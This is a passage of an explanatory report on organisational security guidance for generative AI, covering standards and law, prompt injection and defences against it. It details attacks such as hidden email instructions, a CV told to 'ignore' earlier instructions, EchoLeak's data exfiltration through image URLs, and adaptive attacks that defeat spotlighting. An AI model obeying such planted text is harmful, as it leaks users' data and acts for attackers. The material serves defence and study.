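# Security guidance on prompt injection, unapproved AI use and agent identity in organisations

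## Who issues security guidance on generative AI, and the terms it uses

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code from patterns in large amounts of data. Since 2023, government cyber agencies, standards bodies, a volunteer security community and AI developers have published advice on how organisations can use it without leaking data or giving attackers control of their systems. Most of that advice concerns three problems. In prompt injection, text in a model's input makes it do something the developer or user did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, which reports advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes shadow AI as AI technology outside an organisation's approved systems and processes. The third problem is deciding how AI programs that act on company systems, instead of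 only answering questions, prove their identity and what they may do.

### From language model to agent

A firm might give its staff an AI assistant for office work. The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant produces everything, from a refusal to a table of sales figures, by repeating this step.

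Suppose an accountant at the firm asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's last three emails. The model receives a system prompt, then her request, then the three emails and perhaps a page of the firm's payment policy that a search has fetched. Together these are called the context. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, defines a system prompt as a predefined set of instructions that guides the model's behaviour. The context reaches the model as one run of text, and the model has no dependable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on. If someone has planted an instruction in one of the supplier's emails, that is indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs access only to something the assistant will later read, not to the assistant itself.

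In its simplest form, the assistant is a chat tool that gives the accountant a summary to read. It cannot act on the summary itself, for example by paying an invoice. The summary may still mislead her, and any data she pasted in has gone to whoever runs the service.

Now the firm connects the assistant to its mailboxes, calendars and payment system. Each connection is a tool, a function the model can call. The model still only writes text, but that text now includes structured requests, such as a request to send a given message to a given address. Ordinary software carries out each request and adds the result to the context, which the model reads before writing the next step. An agent is an LLM that runs in such a loop and plans its own steps with limited human involvement. The accountant can tell it to sort out the overdue invoices without specifying the steps.

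Six government agencies made much the same distinction between generative and agentic AI in May 2026, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They say generative AI makes content for people to use or act on, while agentic AI connects to other software and takes actions itself. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of a task. The distinction is less clear in real products. For security purposes, a chat tool becomes a small agent when it gains a button for sending email, even if its maker doesn't call it one.

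### Four terms from older computer security

Much of the vocabulary in this guidance is decades older than LLMs, and it is easiest to grasp with physical keys.

A credential is a secret or token that proves identity or carries permission. A hotel key card is a physical example, since it opens the lock for whoever holds it. Digital credentials include passwords, API keys (strings that one program presents to another to gain access) and OAuth tokens (which give an application limited access that a user has approved). The office assistant needs a credential for every system it uses, and a thief who copies one can act as the assistant.

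Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person making the request.

A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. This can happen even when the program is not malicious and its access controls work correctly. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to do so, even though the insider does not.

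Blast radius means everything an attacker could reach or damage after taking over one component. The office assistant's blast radius is one person's mail if it can read only one mailbox, but it includes the firm's bank balance if it can approve payments. Least privilege is the main way to reduce the blast radius.

### Who writes the guidance

National cyber agencies write most of the guidance addressed to organisations in general. The Australian guidance has co-authors from the United States (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA, and the National Security Agency), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Five of the six agencies belong to signals intelligence services, which probably explains much of the attention their advice gets. The agencies "strongly recommend" measures, but a private firm breaks no rule by ignoring their advice. The Canadian Centre for Cyber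 Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* is addressed to organisations considering whether to develop or deploy agents.

Public bodies may have less freedom to set guidance aside. Ireland's cyber agency, NCSC-IE, wrote *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) to accompany the government's general guidelines on AI in the public service and cover the security obligations that follow from them. An Irish department would presumably find the document harder to disregard than a private company would.

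Standards bodies number their provisions and give words such as "shall" fixed meanings, so that an assessor can check against them. ETSI is one of Europe's recognised standards organisations. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes frameworks and taxonomies for voluntary use, including its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and a catalogue of attacks on machine learning systems.

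OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community of security practitioners best known for ranked lists of risks, which organisations can choose whether to follow. Its generative AI branch keeps a Top 10 for applications that use LLMs and another for agents. In its announcement of the 2026 LLM list, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) reported more than 30,000 members, a figure that comes from LinkedIn. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, said in the announcement that the 2025 edition captured what practitioners were seeing, and that for 2026 the project tested their views against thousands of real incidents. That makes the newer ranking better evidence than the older one. However, security vendors sponsor the project, and some of them sell products that address the risks on the list.

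AI developers publish product documentation that describes which settings an administrator can change, what the product logs and what a connector can access. They know their products best, but they also have the strongest interest in making them look safe. A customer's contract or terms of service may give parts of this documentation some legal force, but otherwise it is not binding.

These groups often cite one another. The ETSI standard, for example, cites NIST, OWASP and the Australian, German and British agencies, as well as Google, Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI. Agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests.

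### The UK code and ETSI EN 304 223

The European standard is the clearest case of such borrowing. In November 2023 the NCSC published guidelines for secure AI system development, which 19 international partners endorsed. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) built on those guidelines. The government argued that AI needed a separate code because it differs from other software, including in its exposure to data poisoning (planting corrupt examples in the data a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection. In a 2024 consultation, 80% of respondents backed the plan.

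The government always intended the code for international use. It took the code to ETSI, which published a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and a full European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* describes the same history. The European Standard mainly added authority, because national standards organisations voted to approve it, as SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reported. The thirteen principles, which range from staff training to the disposal of old models, stayed almost word for word the same, so agreement between the code and the standard counts as one opinion.

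Both texts assign duties by role. In the running example, the company that built the assistant is the Developer, the firm that installs it is a System Operator, the accountant is an End-user, and whoever sets the permissions on the firm's data is a Data Custodian. One organisation can hold several roles. Under the provision closest to least privilege, Developers and System Operators "shall" make sure the AI system has only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and assess the risk of those permissions.

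The UK government defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code", so a firm has to do everything marked "shall" only if it wants to claim it follows the code. ETSI's drafting rules ban the word "must" except in direct citation.

The standard's one hard deadline applies to standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse EN 304 223 nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. No EU law underlies the standard; the catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under directives and regulations. The UK government (2025) committed to updating its code to mirror the ETSI version, but as of May 2026 its page still recorded no update.

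### Where a contract or a law makes it binding

A contract is the quickest way to make voluntary guidance binding. A buyer can include EN 304 223 in a tender, and the supplier that signs the contract then owes the buyer compliance. ETSI designed the standard to spread through supply chains this way. It requires operators to carry out due diligence on any external providers they work with, and recommends that they ensure those providers also follow the standard. It also recommends that contracts with cloud companies that help deliver the system support compliance.

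The EU's AI Act comes closest of any law to making AI security advice compulsory, but its main cybersecurity duty covers "high-risk" systems, so it reaches fewer offices than its reputation suggests. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The measures must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, address data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not name prompt injection, but the last phrase plausibly covers it.

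The duty does not apply yet. It was due on 2 August 2026 for many systems, and a few days beforehand the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, largely because the technical standards were late. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, a group in which the National Law Review includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure;
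- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

High-risk systems already on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An assistant used to draft emails is most likely not high-risk, but it probably would be if the personnel department used it to rank job applicants.

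Under the amendment, a high-risk system is also treated as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, and meets the conditions there. Once the postponed rules apply, the provider of a high-risk system will need written agreements with the companies that supply its models, tools and components, setting out the information and technical access they will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

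Following EN 304 223 does not guarantee that a company satisfies Article 15 of the AI Act. EU law presumes that a product complies if it follows a "harmonised" standard cited in the Official Journal. The European Commission asked two other bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write that standard for the Act's cybersecurity rules, according to its *General FAQ*. Their draft, CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), was open for public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026 and has yet to go to a formal vote.

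Two other duties in the Act already apply. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya in *Article 55*). The European Commission presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold now under review. The duty protects the model in the developer's data centre but does little directly to protect the accountant's mailbox. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found legal shortcomings in both Article 55 and Article 15.

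The EU duty that does apply to ordinary employers concerns training. Since February 2025, organisations that deploy AI have had an obligation regarding the "AI literacy" of their staff. The July 2026 amendment softened this obligation, so they must now take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. The article does not specify whether staff should learn about security.

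### The documents in order of date

- 2023: *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, NIST
- 2023: *AI Security Concerns in a Nutshell*, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security
- November 2023: *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, NCSC
- 31 January 2025: *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, UK government
- April 2025: TS 104 223, ETSI
- December 2025: EN 304 223, ETSI
- 13 March 2026: latest update of the prompt risks page in the UK government's *AI Insights*
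- May 2026: *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies
- 15 May 2026: draft prEN 18282 opens for comment, CEN
- 2 September 2026: *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, OWASP GenAI Security Project
- 7 September 2026: blog post on shadow AI, NCSC

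## How prompt injection works and how often it is recorded

The model receives the developer's instructions, the accountant's request for a summary and her supplier's emails as a single text. The software around the model may separate them with headings or markers, but those are text too. For each token of the summary, the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, given everything before it, and the software picks one.

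Nothing in that process checks who wrote what. LLMs follow instructions because their developers trained them on many examples of a request followed by a text that fulfils it. The most likely continuation of a request is therefore usually one that carries it out, and a request inside the supplier's email can shift the probabilities in the same way as the accountant's own. The blogger Eric (2026) writes in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that, in programming terms, tokens from the system prompt, the user and the retrieved documents all have the same type.

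Suppose the supplier's email ends with a line in white text that tells any software summarising the email to list a new bank account as already confirmed. If this works, the accountant sees an ordinary email and a summary with the wrong account number. The attempt may well fail, because developers also train models to give the developers' instructions priority, and because success depends on the hidden line's wording and position, but an attacker who can send a hundred emails needs only one to work.

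The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the UK NCSC's blog, NCSC technical director David C defines it by the developer's mistake. The developer combines instructions and untrusted content in one prompt, then treats the response as if a robust boundary had separated them. On this definition, the error is an assumption built into the application, not a malfunction of the model.

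### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing. A customer might get a shop's chatbot to grant a discount the shop never offered, or to reveal its system prompt. The UK government calls the latter prompt leaking. Indirect injection comes from a third party, like the supplier with the white text. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with hidden text on a web page that overrode a chatbot's rules, as Reddy and Gujral recount in *EchoLeak* (2025). The UK government's guidance also warns of instructions inside images attached to emails. Attackers choose images in the hope that the software handling them has weaker defences.

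Indirect prompt injection is harder for an employer to guard against, because a firm can decide who logs in to its internal assistant but has much less control over who sends the firm email.

Jailbreaking instead targets the limits that a developer has trained into the model. Someone who uses role play to get weapon instructions from a chatbot has jailbroken it, even if no confidential data or untrusted document was involved. The supplier whose email changes the accountant's summary has not broken such a limit, because writing down an account number is not forbidden. A single piece of text can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak.

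Writers don't distinguish clearly between prompt injection and jailbreaking. Reddy and Gujral list a well-known jailbreak among their examples of prompt injection. OWASP's definition, as given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, covers any input, from a legitimate or malicious user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. This includes jailbreaks and even accidents. OWASP's low incident count is more puzzling because such a broad definition should produce a high one.

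### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack that has been around for nearly 30 years. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a web page has a box for a supplier's name, and the program behind it pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that looks up invoices. A visitor can type a quotation mark and then some SQL. The database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest as part of the command. An attacker may be able to copy or change the whole database this way.

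The cure is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the data separately. The program first sends a command with a gap in it:

`SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE supplier = ?`

The database determines from this what operation to perform. It receives the name only afterwards, as a value to compare with the names in the supplier column. If the visitor has typed SQL, the database searches for a supplier with that text as its name, finds none and returns nothing. The protection doesn't depend on recognising suspicious input, so no input can get round it, however it is worded. David C points out that fixes for other old flaws, such as buffer overflows, also work by enforcing a separation between data and instructions.

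An equivalent for LLMs would need a second input channel, for material that can affect the content of an answer but never the task. No such channel exists. According to David C, there is no "data" or "instruction" inside an LLM, "only ever 'next token'". Also, while a database can compare a name without interpreting it, a model cannot summarise an email unless the email's words influence what it writes, and attackers exploit that influence. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, label the data, or try to detect attacks, but David C describes all of these as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't make one.

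His conclusion is more careful than his title. He writes that injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. This means that nobody can currently offer a guarantee, but it leaves open the possibility that successful attacks could become rare. A model that failed once in ten million attempts would be good enough for many offices. However, a low average failure rate can be misleading because attackers don't send average text. They try variations until one works and then reuse it.

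Opinion within OWASP has moved the same way. Steve Wilson, who founded its LLM list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that when the list began, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could largely avoid with enough care. He now considers that assumption false and says attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, though he gave no measurements. His OWASP colleague Ariel Fogel still called injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026).

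David C's larger worry is a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites whose developers had done little about the risk. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection. Developers building on LLMs are, if anything, worse off than web developers were in 2010, because they have no equivalent of the cure that was available then.

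### The inherently confusable deputy

David C suggests dropping the SQL comparison and thinking of the LLM as a confused deputy, the program described in the previous section that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone with fewer. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy. For example, the software-update agent that deleted firewall logs for an insider could have first checked whether the insider had the right to delete them. An LLM cannot reliably identify whose request it is carrying out, so he calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

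His example is a recruitment system that gives the model an instruction to score whether a CV meets the firm's requirements, followed by the CV. One candidate has added a hidden instruction to ignore the earlier ones and approve the CV for interview. If this works, the candidate has used the system's power to approve CVs, which they do not have themselves.

Someone who thinks of prompt injection as SQL injection will look for a way to clean the CV, while someone who thinks of it as a confused deputy will ask what the system can do at a stranger's request. If the system's score only affects the order in which a recruiter reads the applications, the hidden text gets the cheat a better place in the pile. If the system sends out invitations and rejections by itself, the same text gets the cheat an interview, and an honest candidate may lose one.

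If a system can call tools, David C says, the possible damage from prompt injection is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection describes a similar case, quoted in *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術. An attacker plants text somewhere ordinary but trusted, such as a support ticket or feedback form. An employee's LLM reads the text and uses that employee's higher privileges to copy out code or database contents. David C advises reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, chiefly with ordinary software that restricts what the system can do. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the job may not suit an LLM.

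### EchoLeak: an email that could empty Copilot's context

The best-documented case in a widely used office product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, found in January 2025. Copilot is Microsoft's assistant for its office software. Only an organisation's own staff can use it, and it answers their questions by searching their emails, files, internal sites and Teams chats. Ravia (2025) describes the attack from the finders' side in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

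The researchers sent an employee an email from outside the company. It contained no malware. Its instructions were worded as if for the employee and never mentioned AI, so they passed the classifier Microsoft used to catch injection attempts. The email was also long and covered a range of routine office subjects, so that Copilot's search would probably pick up part of it whatever the employee asked.

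The employee then asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine internal material, and all of it entered the context. Following the planted instructions, Copilot took the most sensitive information in that context and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. Browsers load images automatically, so the employee's browser requested the address, which contained the stolen data.

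The attack also got past two more of Microsoft's defences. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed links written in a less common way. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address on request. This service delivered the data when it fetched a page from the attacker's address. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't list it as a source. According to Reddy and Gujral, the victim would have seen something indistinguishable from a broken image.

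Anything in Copilot's context could have leaked this way: the chat history, the files and messages it had fetched, and details loaded in advance, such as the names of the user and the organisation. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, neither an administrator's settings nor an employee's caution would have prevented it. Under the definitions in the previous section, Copilot was acting as a chat tool because it could only display an answer, but that was enough to leak the data.

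Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began work on it in the spring and completed a fix on its own servers in May. On 11 June 2025, Microsoft published an advisory under the number CVE-2025-32711. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws.) The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and customers had nothing to install, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Reddy and Gujral mention changes that strip the troublesome links and images out of incoming material, and reported options to keep external messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. These changes close routes into and out of the model but don't enable it to tell an instruction from an email.

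There is no evidence that anyone used EchoLeak maliciously. Ravia makes the stronger claim that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, which is hard to be sure of because a victim would notice so little of the attack. Reddy and Gujral describe a demonstration by researchers rather than a theft, although they call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He expects the same result wherever a system combines access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way of sending data out.

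### What OWASP counted

EchoLeak shows that a serious attack was possible. The largest attempt to measure how often such attacks happen comes from OWASP, which put its 2026 list of LLM risks online in early August, about a month before the formal announcement. Wilson told ReversingLabs that, for the incident data new to this edition, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to read the records, and they found enough detail in 6,639 (86%) to assign a category.

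The practitioners' vote still made up 75% of the ranking and the incident data 25%. In Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads explain that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people doing the work. The 25% weight was enough to change a risk's rank where the vote and the data differed widely. Invicti, which sells security testing, gives the fullest account of those differences in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

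| Risk | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Vote compared with incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote; outside the top ten on incidents alone |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Close agreement |
| Excessive agency (a system with more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs) | 6 | 3 | Agreement that agents are where the damage occurs |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom in the vote; near the top on incidents |

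Practitioners' opinion keeps prompt injection in first place, but the vote's heavy weight doesn't fully explain the ranking. In a weighted average of places, where the lowest score ranks first, prompt injection would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, since it came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data. Sensitive information disclosure would rank above it with a score of 2 if it came second in both. OWASP presumably combined some kind of points instead, so that a large enough lead in the vote could make up for a poor showing in the data.

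The two kinds of database also record different things. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them, so EchoLeak has an entry despite having no known victims. A database of AI harms presumably depends on someone noticing the harm and making it public. An invented court citation or a wrong medical answer is easy to notice, which may be part of the reason misinformation was recorded so often.

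### Why so few recorded attacks

OWASP attributes the gap to good defence, which it calls a "defense effect". "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," says its report, as quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. This is plausible, because a successful defence leaves little to see, but OWASP's explanation doesn't include a count of blocked attacks. Help Net Security, Invicti and ReversingLabs all repeat the explanation without providing one, and Invicti states as fact that the low number of recorded exploits measures defensive spending.

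There is little evidence so far that strong defences explain why few prompt injection incidents are recorded. Companies also work hard to keep confidential data from leaking, yet sensitive information disclosure ranks high in the same records. And if few incidents mean strong defences while many mean a serious threat, no result could have moved prompt injection down the list. EchoLeak doesn't fit the explanation well either. Microsoft is a very well-resourced defender, yet the email got past its classifier, its link filter and its list of approved domains. As far as anyone knows, customers were protected because researchers found the hole first. One bypass doesn't show how many cruder attempts the same filters stopped, so defences may still be keeping the number of incidents down.

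The way OWASP sorted the records could account for much of the gap, even if defenders had no effect on it. Prompt injection is how an attack begins, but people usually report what happened afterwards. Ravia writes that EchoLeak fits three categories on OWASP's list, though he thinks injection fits best. Reddy and Gujral go through the attack step by step and assign it to five, including excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. Microsoft's advisory mentions both "AI command injection" and the disclosure of information, and a classifier that had to choose one could reasonably choose either. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that arranges the ten risks by their part in an attack, from entry points through amplifiers to final impacts. If the classifiers tended to file incidents by impact, some that began with injection would be counted under categories for later stages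 of the attack. Publishing the number of records that mention injection anywhere, whatever their main category, would largely settle this.

Poor detection is another possible explanation, and a strong one for attacks on real organisations. A victim of EchoLeak would have seen a broken image and no suspicious source. To reconstruct what had happened, a security team would need a record of what the model read and wrote. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. He also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably need several tries. Without such logs, a firm could discover that data had leaked but not that an email caused it. Detection matters less for the vulnerability databases, since researchers can find and report a flaw that no one has exploited.

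Under-reporting affects both kinds of record. A firm that finds an injection flaw in an assistant it built for its own use can fix it and tell nobody. Providers of online services can also repair flaws without their customers noticing. Microsoft did so in May 2025, though it published an advisory a few weeks later. The law doesn't fill the gap, because although a new European reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as "aimed elsewhere". Companies also keep quiet about other embarrassing failures, so under-reporting would keep injection out of the top ten only if it affected injection unusually strongly.

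The remaining possibility is that few people, or at least few capable ones, are attempting prompt injection. Some direct evidence comes from Google and the security company Forcepoint, which each published a search of the public web for planted instructions in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) summarises both. Google drew on an archive of 2–3 billion pages a month. Both companies found harmless examples, such as pranks that make an assistant write like a bird, and malicious ones that aimed to steal credentials or delete files. Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction for any agent able to make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools.

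Google also measured a 32% rise in malicious examples between November 2025 and February 2026. This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many pages contained them. People with no criminal background are also attempting prompt injection. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reports that a US court filing contained white text on a white background, an old trick for influencing search engines. Vulnerability databases are unlikely to include such attempts.

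The web searches counted planted text on public pages, not successful attacks. They would have missed EchoLeak's route, which ran through a private mailbox. Still, they suggest that attempts are common and mostly crude, which could explain the low incident count even if defences are not unusually good. The count may also be low because attackers have had little to gain. Forcepoint considers a browser assistant a low-risk target if it can only summarise, but worth attacking if it can send email or make payments, and organisations have only recently begun to give assistants those powers. If that is the main reason for the low count, incidents will rise as organisations connect more tools. If OWASP is right about defenders, that growth should first bring a rise in blocked attempts, which the providers that run the filters can count.

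## Filtering, marking and training against prompt injection

Three defences can help an office's assistant summarise the supplier's email without obeying the hidden line about a new bank account. Software can screen the email before the model reads it, or mark it as untrusted when adding it to the context, and the model's developer can train the model to give little weight to instructions in emails. Each defence can make an attack less likely to work, but none stops every attack. Published tests disagree widely about how much the defences help, mostly because some tests used attacks tailored to the target and others didn't.

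### Screening the email before the model reads it

A classifier usually does the screening. It scores how closely a piece of text, such as an email or a search result, resembles an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the surrounding software withholds the text or stops the task. Developers typically build these classifiers by training a small language model on examples of ordinary text and known attacks. Classifiers appeal to firms largely because they can be placed in front of almost any assistant without changing it.

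A deny-list is a filter that blocks particular phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". David C of the NCSC advises developers to be wary of deny-lists because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier copes better with rewording, but it still learns from attacks already collected, and the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier.

Many injected instructions would also be harmless in another context. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request to transfer fifty dollars to a certain account, which is fine if the user types it but an attack if it comes from a document. Business email is full of instructions to the reader, so a classifier that treated every instruction as suspect would flag many genuine messages. Lowering the classifier's threshold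 also increases false alarms. If 20,000 genuine emails arrive in a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them, the assistant misses 100 real messages, and someone will soon switch the filter off.

### Marking the email as untrusted

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft call their method spotlighting. Software changes the look of the untrusted text, and the system prompt describes the change and instructs the model never to obey anything written that way. The simplest version, delimiting, puts a special symbol at the start and end of the email. Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so that the model reads "Please^pay^this^invoice". Encoding rewrites the whole email in a scheme such as base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Capable models can read the encoded text directly.

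To test these, the researchers generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. They tested OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without any protection, the attack worked on 50–60% of them. A warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding to 0.0%. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. Datamarking did not measurably harm the model's ordinary work, but encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at it, so the researchers recommended encoding only for the most capable models of the time.

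These results are now mainly of historical interest, and even in 2024 they covered a narrow case. All the attacks were of one kind, and none was written to beat spotlighting. The researchers also counted an attack as successful only if it took over the response completely. The accountant's worst outcome, a normal-looking summary with one wrong account number, would have counted as a failed attack. A looser count showed the same trends, but it was also based on traces of a keyword, which are easier to spot than a false fact.

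The researchers described how an attacker might get round each version. Someone who knows the delimiter can type it into the email and appear to end the untrusted part early, so they advised against using delimiters at all. Datamarking that replaces spaces with a marker doesn't work on text without spaces. If the encoding is a simple reversible cipher, an attacker can write a message that the cipher turns into a plain instruction. To make the marker in datamarking hard to guess, the researchers recommended picking a new random one for every request. Five characters drawn from a set of 30 give 30^5, or 24.3 million, possible markers, so stealing yesterday's system prompt is little help in guessing today's marker.

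It is less clear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suggested that it makes the text's source easier for the model to identify, but said they did not clearly understand the effect. Google tried a version that inserts a marker every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack phrases, while the model could still summarise the email. If that is right, marking works more by garbling the attack than by showing the model who wrote the text, and the protection probably varies between languages.

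### Training the model to rank its sources

The third control changes the model itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), by researchers at OpenAI, compares an LLM to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine. Real operating systems give most programs fewer privileges. The paper proposes a similar ranking for models, which should follow the higher-ranked source when instructions conflict. In the accountant's case, the developer's system prompt ranks above her request, which ranks above anything in the supplier's email.

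Developers teach this ranking by inventing conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one, then training the model on responses that follow the higher one. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the first such method, which used three levels and trained GPT-3.5 first to imitate good responses and then on human ratings. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), ordinary training data has a similar effect even when nobody intends it, because in recorded conversations the assistant almost always does what the system prompt requires.

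The ranking depends on the software labelling each piece of text correctly. A model trained to give system prompts extra weight will do the same for an email that the software has mislabelled as a system prompt, or that contains a convincing imitation of the label. *When Context Gets Root* cites attacks that forge labels this way.

A ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. The white text in the supplier's email doesn't contradict the accountant's request for a summary, because it is written as one more fact to include. An attacker can also present a harmful action as a necessary step in the user's task. According to the 2026 training paper, no published training method uses more than three or four levels, or bases the training penalty on how serious a violation is. An agent that reads system rules, user requests, messages from other agents and web pages may need finer distinctions.

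### Attackers who adapt

In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* how much a test result can depend on the attacker. CAISI tested an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to injection, in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from ETH Zurich. While doing a legitimate task, the agent came across planted instructions to do something else. The strongest attack included with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time.

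CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the simulated office tasks and testing them on tasks they had held back. The best attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated travel, Slack and banking environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the target. The model was the same in both measurements, so a buyer who saw only the 11% success rate of AgentDojo's old attacks would have underestimated the agent's vulnerability.

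Nine months later, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did the same to 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes an attack, tries it and uses a score for how close it came to improve the next attempt. The team also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Some of the 12 defences target jailbreaks; the table gives results for most of those that target prompt injection.

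| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against known attacks | Succeeded in every case tested |
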